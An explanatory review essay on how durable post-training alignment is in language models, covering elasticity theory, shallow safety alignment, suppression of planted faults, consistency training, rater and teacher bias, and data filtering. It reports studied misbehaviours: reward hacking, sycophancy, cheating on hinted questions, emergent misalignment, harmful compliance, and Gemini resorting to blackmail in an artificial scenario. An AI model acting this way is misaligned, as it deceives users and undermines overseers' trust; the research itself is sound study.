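Suppose alignment turns an original model $p_0$ into an aligned model $p_1$. Inverse alignment is a further round of training that uses far less data than the alignment did and turns $p_1$ into a model $p_0'$ that behaves almost like the original:

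$$\rho(p_0', p_0) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\rho$ measures the difference in behaviour and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a simple procedure can achieve this.

Their explanation treats training as data compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets means finding one code that compresses them all. Each dataset influences the shared code in proportion to its size. Suppose pretraining uses a million documents, alignment uses 1,000, and later fine-tuning uses 100. The fine-tuning set is 10% the size of the alignment set but only 0.01% the size of the pretraining set, so it affects how well the code compresses the alignment data far more than how well it compresses the pretraining data.

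The main theorem compares these two effects. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ describe how well the model compresses the pretraining data $D_1$ and the alignment data $D_2$, and let $D_3$ be the new data. Then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". In the example, $k$ is 1,000, so new data would change the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

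The proof makes the strong assumptions that the three datasets are independent of one another and that their probabilities follow identical Pareto distributions, in which a few values are very large. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation. More seriously, the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so the order of training has no effect. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually includes no pretraining data, which can give recent examples influence far out of proportion to their number.

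The direction of the effect is also in doubt. The paper defines $\gamma$ as a constant minus the length of the code, so $\gamma$ rises as compression improves, but the paper then interprets a rise as deterioration. Under the paper's definition, the theorem implies that a little unrelated data helps the model compress the alignment data. The theorem therefore offers less support for the claim that models return to their pretrained behaviour than for the claim that new data have a greater effect on smaller datasets.

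### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, one of which, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each at three points. They trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). The training loss was lower for the backward step in all 27 comparisons, but some of the differences were tiny. For Llama 2 7B on safety data, the losses between the first two checkpoints were 0.273 backward and 0.281 forward. The two directions also used different texts, so answers from earlier checkpoints may simply have been easier to learn.

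Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster when later trained on opposing examples. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive reviews or safe answers scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off.

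The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text (2 to 3 trillion tokens). This is worrying if it holds for the largest models, because parameter counts and pretraining datasets have grown enormously since then. But larger models and those trained on more text may learn any new behaviour faster. A model with a higher score also has more room to drop, and training on negative reviews teaches negativity directly, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

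Ji and colleagues also trained models in the reverse order, with negative examples first and positive ones afterwards, and found the same pattern. Rebound can therefore help alignment by making a recently learned fault easier to remove. Tice and colleagues found no sign of elasticity when they continued training their assistants on harmless material.

Knowledge from pretraining appears fairly durable. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models and counted the questions a model answered correctly before further training but incorrectly afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on base models caused low to moderate forgetting. This fits the idea that large datasets leave lasting effects, but the study tested facts and skills. A tendency such as favouring one group over another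 may behave differently.

### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound differently. They derive how each step of SFT changes the probability of an aligned answer. The change depends on a driving force from the new examples and a rebound force from the model's current habits. In a simplified case where the score of each token changes independently, the rebound force is

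$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{+}_i)^2 \;+\; \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{-}_i)^2$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities that the model will give an aligned or a misaligned answer, and $\tilde\pi^+_i$ and $\tilde\pi^-_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ coming next in each kind of answer. A negative result pushes the model away from alignment.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and its misaligned answers begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. The force is −0.89 if every aligned answer begins with the same token, but only −0.08 if aligned answers also begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. Narrow, repetitive training data should therefore produce less durable alignment, and controlled experiments that varied the diversity of the safety data were consistent with this.

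The formula has no separate term for the pretraining data. It implies that strongly misaligned models are as reversible as strongly aligned ones, which matches Ji and colleagues' reversed experiment. The derivation assumes that training on one example affects others in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning, which is more plausible when fine-tuning is short.

Huang and colleagues also found that after a model's alignment had weakened, repeating the alignment training restored it faster than the first round had produced it. So alignment, like a suppressed bias, can leave a trace in the model even when it no longer shows in the answers.

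The content of the new data matters as well as the amount. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the examples most likely to trigger reversion are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have written. If so, a developer could protect alignment partly by choosing later training examples carefully.

### Safety training that changed only the first words

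A different explanation for fragile alignment is that safety training affected too little of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 and Gemma assistants. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Within harmful answers, its token probabilities differed from those of its base model mainly in the first few tokens.

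The base model could already continue a refusal before any safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore produce good test scores by teaching the model little more than to start its answers with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues explain why SFT and RLHF allowed this shortcut. People who write example answers do not normally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, so the model has no such examples to imitate in SFT. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what follows one, which is another form of the coverage problem in preference optimisation.

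Safety training mainly affected the opening of an answer, so it was vulnerable to anything that changed that opening. This included further fine-tuning, which altered the first tokens most. To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. This extended the effect of safety training further into the answer and often made the model more robust.

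Later work also found that depth depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version across three models. Both versions are post-training, so post-training does not have to be as shallow as standard DPO.

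### Suppressing planted faults

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of durability between methods. It uses two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault. One cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The other had learned to write insecure code and also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

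The researchers suppressed each fault with several methods, including SFT, GRPO and a new variant of GRPO called PEARL. For PEARL, they saved bad answers from the faulty model and cut them off at random points. They then trained the model to continue these answers as well as answer ordinary prompts, and rewarded it only for the part it wrote itself. This way, the model could learn to recover from mistakes it no longer made on its own.

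The exploit rate for the cheating organism is based on the questions the model answers correctly without the hint. It is the share of those questions on which the model switches to the planted wrong answer when the hint is present. OpenAI's released GPT-OSS-20B had a rate of 26.1%, and training it to cheat raised this to 70.3%. The table shows the rate after suppression and after two kinds of later training.

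| GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 examples of the original cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |

SFT and GRPO looked almost equally successful at first, but both lost much of their effect when training on cheating resumed. PEARL's effect lasted better, but the fault still returned. Training on unrelated reasoning data also raised the rate, though it stayed well below the released model's 26.1%. Some of this increase could be a drift towards the released model's behaviour instead of a return of the planted fault.

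In the second organism, by contrast, further training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring the misbehaviour back after any of the three suppression methods. Before suppression, 29.5% of this organism's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. SFT reduced this to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%, with GRPO and PEARL each starting from a short round of SFT. In the run that continued training on reasoning data after SFT, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

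The methods did differ when the models were trained on insecure code again. After 18,000 examples, the rate was 14.8% for SFT, 6.3% for GRPO and 1.7% for PEARL. The released model, which had not been through suppression, reached 26.5% with the same training. PEARL had therefore made the model more resistant to this fault than it originally was, which is hard to explain if post-training can only hide behaviour temporarily.

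He and colleagues also tried to find out why PEARL's effect lasted. Using a method adapted from Qi and colleagues, they applied supervised training to recoveries from the same unfinished answers. The final rate was 12.5%, so seeing bad openings was not enough. In a separate comparison that gave GRPO as many sampled answers as PEARL, GRPO ended at 1.5% and PEARL at 0.12%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to account for much of the advantage over SFT, and practice at recovering from bad openings added to it.

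PEARL's advantage did not hold on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where SFT was about equally durable after training on 500 new examples of cheating and more durable after 2,000. SFT's training examples dealt directly with the hints, which may be the best approach to a fault with a clear trigger. GRPO without initial SFT failed on this model, leaving an exploit rate of 74.8% and reducing accuracy on ordinary questions to 25.1%. Training on reasoning data then lowered the exploit rate to 5.2%, so unrelated training can remove a fault as well as revive one.

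GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's rewards and judged the answers in the insecure-code experiment, which could have inflated PEARL's results. However, PEARL kept its advantage when other models judged the answers. The larger limitation is that the researchers implanted both faults by fine-tuning, with 2,000 and 6,000 examples. Pretraining may reinforce a social stereotype in millions of contexts, and nobody knows whether PEARL would suppress one as durably. If Ji and colleagues are right, the implanted faults were also unusually easy to keep suppressed, because a model returning to its pretrained behaviour would mostly move away from them.

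### Rewarding good conduct in many settings

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can make good behaviour persist. They wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. These conversations replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the ordinary mix alone.

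The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that its training had not targeted, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. The improvement depended on what was rewarded, because when the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked.

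The team first tested persistence with prompts that told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompting the models to act as a careful medical adviser improved both about equally. The training had made the new model more resistant to harmful prompts without making it less responsive to useful ones.

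The next test trained models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | −0.27 | −0.16 |

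Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. By contrast, pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI gave no such protection against bad medical advice in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The models and training differed too much for a direct comparison, but protection against a later fault evidently doesn't have to come from pretraining.

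Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence on fine-tuning preliminary. The weaker model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. The prompt test used a properly matched comparison model but involved no further training. Together, the tests make it plausible that the effects of post-training can last, but they do not show that the beneficial traits caused the resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

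### Further training can strengthen a fault

Making a model's behaviour more stable helps only if the behaviour is good. Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers, for example across different wordings of a question or repeated attempts at it. Developers like the method because it needs few human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on 108 model organisms with four kinds of fault.

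In five of the methods, the model produces its own training answers. The table shows the share of runs in which these methods reduced each fault. It also shows the average change produced by another method, activation consistency training, which makes a model's activations on a prompt with a misleading cue resemble those on a clean prompt.

| Fault | Runs in which self-generated answers reduced it | Change with activation consistency training |
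|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Reliance on spurious patterns | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle because a model exploits one test by guessing its cases and another by repeating itself, which leaves training no single habit to reinforce. Sycophantic answers usually follow the same pattern of praise and agreement, and training for consistency strengthens it. As evidence, they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts and found that the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, by a measure based on KL divergence.

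Earlier post-training also affected the outcome. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in model organisms built from Llama base models, but barely changed it in those built from instruction-tuned versions. The order of training stages can therefore matter as much as the stages themselves, contrary to the assumption in Ji and colleagues' theorem. Results may also change with model size. In exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment but worsened reward hacking.

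### Is post-training shallow by nature?

Most of the evidence links shallow alignment to particular post-training methods. Qi and colleagues traced it to a lack of training on how to continue after a bad opening, and researchers have since reduced the problem with other forms of post-training. He and colleagues suppressed the same fault with different methods, then applied the same insecure-code training. The misalignment rate ended at 1.7% with PEARL, 6.3% with GRPO and 14.8% with SFT. If post-training were inherently shallow, the choice of method should have made much less difference.

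Further training can weaken anything a network has learned, including what it learned in pretraining. Every method that He and colleagues tested on GPT-OSS-20B became less effective when the model was trained to cheat again. The alignment priors that Tice and colleagues built into their base models did not withstand harmful training either, so moving alignment work into pretraining would not make a model's good behaviour permanent. For a developer who controls all later training, the more relevant risk is that ordinary, unrelated data will weaken the model's alignment. In the experiments here, such data modestly weakened the suppression of cheating and did not weaken the suppression of broad misalignment.

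Elasticity could still hold for biases that pretraining has reinforced many times. The closest case in these experiments is GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to follow misleading hints, which the released model had before He and colleagues planted anything. After they suppressed this tendency and trained the model on 6,000 unrelated examples, the rate had risen less than halfway back to its original 26.1% with SFT and GRPO, and less than a tenth of the way with PEARL. However, OpenAI had already post-trained the model, so even this tendency may not have come from pretraining.

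## Can new rewards or new post-training data correct a bias at its source?

A bias in an assistant can come from at least three sources: the pretraining text, the raters or reward model, and the teacher, which is the model developers often use to write the example responses for SFT. Further training can change the rewards or the examples, but fixing one source may leave the others as they were. If an assistant favours men for engineering jobs because its teacher did, hiring fairer raters will not change the examples the assistant was trained on.

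### Opinions in the examples, opinions in the model

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled exactly how often each side of a disagreement appeared in the training examples. They took questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions that records how different groups answered. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed, which left 200 questions for political party, for example. They used half of these questions for training, each in 25 wordings, and the other half to test whether an opinion spread to new questions.

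For each comparison, the team built 11 mixtures, raising the share of examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In this experiment, only the final stage used the chosen mixture, and any earlier stages used a balanced one.

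Their agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $p$ is the first group's share of the examples, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model gives the first or the second group's most common answer. Suppose a model trained on 70% Democratic answers gives the Democratic answer to 80 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 18, and some other answer to two. Its score is 80/98, or about 0.82. That is 12 percentage points above the share in the training data, so the model has amplified the imbalance.

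The table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and the three comparisons. The highest possible average is 25 points. A negative number means the model's opinions were less one-sided than the mixture.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
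| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path amplified the imbalance. On new questions, the models still moved towards the larger group, but by less than expected from the mixture.

Some of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 70:30 split perfectly would choose the 70% answer every time and score 1.0. When Liu and colleagues used the full answer probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most for SFT, but did not disappear.

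DPO's training objective also exaggerates majority preferences. If 70% of the comparisons favour one answer, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The team set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the optimum multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{8.5}$, or nearly 5,000. The model would then choose the majority's answer almost every time, although real training stops short of this optimum.

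Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their opinions then roughly followed the proportions in the data, so models trained on unbalanced data still had unbalanced opinions.

### Undoing an opinion

Next, the team tried to remove opinions that training had already produced. They made 11 versions of each model by SFT on the 11 party mixtures. Llama's versions ranged from an agreement score of 0.00 with Democrats to 0.99. They then continued along each path, using the original mixture until the last stage and trying all 11 mixtures there. (The SFT path had a second round of SFT as its last stage.)

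A second round of SFT restored balance in every version of all three models, with a mixture of between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO preserved more of the old opinion. The Llama version trained only on Republican answers stayed Republican after DPO on an even mixture, and needed about 70% Democratic answers to reach balance. The formula for preference optimisation predicts that an even mixture will leave the bias in place, since evenly split comparisons imply equal rewards.

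GRPO could not make that version balanced even when it rewarded only Democratic answers. It compared eight attempts per question in this experiment. If all eight choose the Republican answer, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is the coverage problem again, but here earlier post-training caused it.

The table shows how many of the 11 versions of each model no final mixture could balance.

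| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| SFT, GRPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

SFT had an advantage in this comparison because its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. The results therefore do not show that SFT is inherently better at removing opinions.

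They also concern only opinions that post-training had created. Before SFT, the base models picked the first option, whatever it said, on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the team could not measure any political opinions from pretraining. The experiment shows that new examples can undo the effect of old ones.

Even then, the old opinion may be partly recoverable. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had ended up Democratic, trained them on 40 examples with Republican answers, and tested them on other questions. Among models with two training stages, those that had been Democratic from the start switched to the Republican answer on 26% of the questions they had previously answered as Democrats, and those that had started out Republican switched on 37%. With three stages, the figures were 28% and 83%. Two models with the same opinions can therefore differ in how easily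 those opinions change.

### A preference label gives no reason

Changing the raters' judgements is harder than changing a mixture of survey answers, because a preference label records which answer the rater preferred but not why. If the better answers share an irrelevant feature, a reward model may learn to reward that feature.

In RLHF, the model being trained usually writes the answers that raters compare, so its tendencies shape its own training data. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed how this can create a feedback loop. Although the title suggests intent, the loop can occur without the model intending to interfere.

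To create such a habit, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that it tended to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

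When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. PPO and DPO then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. In tests that kept the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers, the same process amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism and the promotion of particular brands.

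Hahm and colleagues found that unbiased reward models did not correct the bias. They tested four that had no connection to the trained model and that scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. Selecting the answers these models scored highest still increased mentions of AI, because the trained model's better answers contained them. The increase disappeared only when answers with and without the word were about equally good.

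Here the raters judged quality correctly, so retraining them would not help. A developer would have to break the link between quality and bias, for example by adding good answers without the bias. Two of the three special reward models that the researchers tested limited mentions of AI to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With the third, mentions reached 100% of answers, and the trained model beat the original in more than 90% of comparisons.

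The researchers leave open whether such strong links arise in ordinary training. The loop was also weaker without such a link. When they used a reward model trained on the skewed data to train models that had no such habit, mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama 3.2 3B.

### Correcting for biased raters

Raters may also favour an irrelevant feature for its own sake. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proposed a version of DPO that estimates this bias and separates it from quality. They assume that rater $k$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

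$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k\,[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)]\big)$$

where $r$ is an answer's true quality, $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not, and $\theta_k$ is the strength of the rater's bias. If two answers are equally good and $\theta_k$ is 1, the rater chooses the one with the feature 73% of the time. Training estimates $\theta_k$ together with the model's weights. The model then learns less from a comparison that the favoured feature won, and more from one that it lost.

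To test the method, the researchers added signatures with first names that signal gender and race to the answers in a preference dataset. They simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans. The table shows how often the trained models signed with such names. The BA-DPO figures are for the simplest version of the method, which estimates one shared bias for all raters.

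| Model and type of name | Before DPO | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, women's names | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, women's names | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 56% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused, and a separate model judged the answers to be about as good. With real raters, the researchers could test only surface features. When the smaller model was trained on judgements by 227 people, DPO made its answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows the right length for an answer, so removing the whole increase might have been a mistake.

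The method corrects only the features that the developer names. The labels alone also cannot distinguish a feature that makes answers better from one that all the raters are biased towards, because adding a constant to the quality of every answer with the feature and subtracting it from every $\theta_k$ leaves each predicted choice unchanged. So someone has to decide how common the feature should be. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's rate, along with any bias that model acquired from pretraining or SFT. A developer can set a different target, such as equal rates, but the correction then counteracts the earlier bias without changing its source.

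Ferrara and colleagues did not test a model like the one in *Alignment Tampering*. If nearly all of a model's good answers contain the feature, BA-DPO could wrongly treat their quality as rater bias.

### Preferences in African American English

Another possible remedy is to rewrite the preference data in the language of the group that a model treats unfairly. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tried this for African American English. They suspected that the abundance of Standard American English in pretraining had contributed to the models' bias.

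They measured covert bias, which appears when a prompt suggests a speaker's race through dialect without stating it. The model reads a tweet in one of the two dialects, followed by "He is", and assigns a probability to each of a list of personality traits. For $n$ pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the association score of trait $t$ is

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid a_i)}{p(t \mid s_i)}$$

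where $a_i$ is the tweet in African American English and $s_i$ is its Standard American English version. A positive score links the trait to African American English, and an unbiased model would score zero on every trait.

Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English and neutral traits to Standard American English. Training on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data with DPO and two other preference methods left this pattern largely unchanged. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 of these examples into African American English and trained on the translations.

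After training on the translations, trait scores rose by 0.157 on average, so the typical ratio of probabilities grew by about 17%, and occupation scores rose by 0.194. After training on the original data, trait scores rose by 0.175 and occupation scores hardly changed. A rise across the whole list does not make a model fairer, because the model links more traits and jobs to African American English without changing which ones it links to it most strongly. The overall pattern of bias persisted.

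This is weak evidence that post-training cannot correct dialect bias, because none of the examples directly rewarded the model for judging speakers of both dialects equally. The translated data taught it which answers are helpful or harmless to someone who writes in African American English. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reason to expect their datasets to remove covert bias completely. They also trained only small matrices added to the model, and another language model wrote the dialect text and may have introduced stereotypes.

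Meta's own assistant, Llama 3 Instruct, had much more post-training, and its scores varied less between favourable and unfavourable traits. However, it linked most traits to Standard American English, so the extra training appears to have replaced one bias with another.

### Changing the teacher

The SFT examples looked like a good place to correct Gemini because most of its safety-related properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, versions with no training after SFT scored much like the production models on moral dilemmas, refusals, cheating at a coding task and prompts from real users.

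Deleting the fine-tuning examples that showed an unwanted trait was an obvious next step, but it often failed. The sequel, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in an artificial scenario.

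The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which models wrote the answers. The date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The team then looked for the prompts responsible and found 734 of the 10,000 in which one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail for 540 prompts in which one of the answers involved role-play. Deleting an example stops it from teaching the trait, but the model still generalises from the teacher's other answers, whereas a replacement answer shows it how to behave in the same situation.

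Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher. The Gemini base model showed more distress than the Olmo base model after training on the same Olmo data, so pretraining probably contributed to this trait.

A teacher model's influence can be even harder to detect in the training data. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite opinions answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. For every dataset, training path, group comparison and student model, the students moved on average towards their teacher's opinions, although the data contained no survey questions about those opinions. A filter for political opinions would find little to delete, but the developer could still choose a different teacher.

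Developers can also use new examples to teach a trait they want. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports that Gemini 3 Flash robustly learned a desired trait when trained on conversations in which Gemini shows that trait, and that the
trait carried over to situations unlike those in training.

### When deleting examples works

In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee tested whether deleting training examples is enough to change seven behaviours. They trained the midtrained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 SFT examples, used several methods to find the examples most likely to cause each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

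Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% most closely linked to this habit did not reduce it. The model tended to give politically liberal answers even when the researchers trained it only on coding problems. They suspect that midtraining had already taught the model to play an assistant character with many of these habits, and that any SFT data that brings out the character also brings out the habits. If so, the habits come from the base model, and filtering SFT data cannot remove them.

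The tools themselves could find bad examples. A model trained on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model rated most suspicious reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, had more success with preference data. DPO had made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, another trait that Rosser and Lee found easy to filter. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to find the responsible preference pairs. Deleting them reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%, so correcting examples worked better than removing them, as it had with Gemini.

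In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, described how Goodfire later traced a similar fault to individual examples in Dolci, Olmo 3's public preference dataset. In some of these examples, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, while the rejected answer refused. Goodfire could find these examples because Ai2 publishes every preferred and rejected answer.

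In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, researchers ran the roughly 260,000 preference pairs through the model before training and measured which internal concepts distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. These measurements predicted about 90% of the variation in what DPO strengthened or weakened ($R^2$ = 0.9). Changing the data or the training prevented the loss of safety and kept most of the gain in general performance.

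The method also revealed that DPO had taught the model to invent web links on sensitive subjects and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The team's general tests for sycophancy had missed the praise because it appeared only in this narrow context. Goodfire could only partly correct these two faults, so a fault may be hard to remove even after a developer has traced it to particular data.

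### Remedy or compensation

New rewards or post-training data can correct a bias when they replace the signal that produced it. If the bias came from the teacher or a known fault in the preference labels, the developer can supply different answers or correct the labels. Training the same base model again from the start with the corrected data should then not reintroduce the bias through post-training. A bias shared by all raters is harder to correct because somebody first has to notice it and decide how an unbiased model would behave.

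If a bias comes from the pretraining text, a new reward can only compensate for it. The reward has to outweigh the base model's preference, so a developer who switches to a new base model would have to measure that model's preference and set the reward again. A reward model can also bring in values from its own pretraining, which may bias the correction too. Compensation may still be enough for users if it holds in untested situations and persists through later training. To correct the bias at its source, however, a developer has to change what the base model learns from, for instance by adding examples of aligned behaviour to the pretraining data.

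## What experiments would show the practical limits of post-training?

Most experiments so far have varied either pretraining or post-training, but not both. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text but gave every model the same post-training. Studies that compare post-training methods usually start from base models whose pretraining the researchers did not control. Baines and colleagues came closest to varying both, by comparing SFT with GRPO after different midtraining, but they ran most conditions only once.

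In a factorial experiment, researchers would train a model for every combination of several pretraining mixes and several kinds of post-training. The results could show how much post-training it takes to overcome a difference in pretraining, and whether any amount is enough.

### A design for the missing experiment

Suppose researchers want to study a tendency to favour men for engineering jobs. They could combine these conditions:

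| Part of the experiment | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pretraining mix | Ordinary web text; the same text without examples of the bias; with extra examples of it; with counterexamples added |
| Pretraining runs | Three for each mix, with different random seeds |
| Post-training method | SFT; SFT followed by DPO; SFT followed by GRPO |
| Post-training examples that address the bias | None; 2,000; 200,000 |

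This produces 12 base models and 108 assistants. Every assistant would also receive the same large set of ordinary post-training examples.

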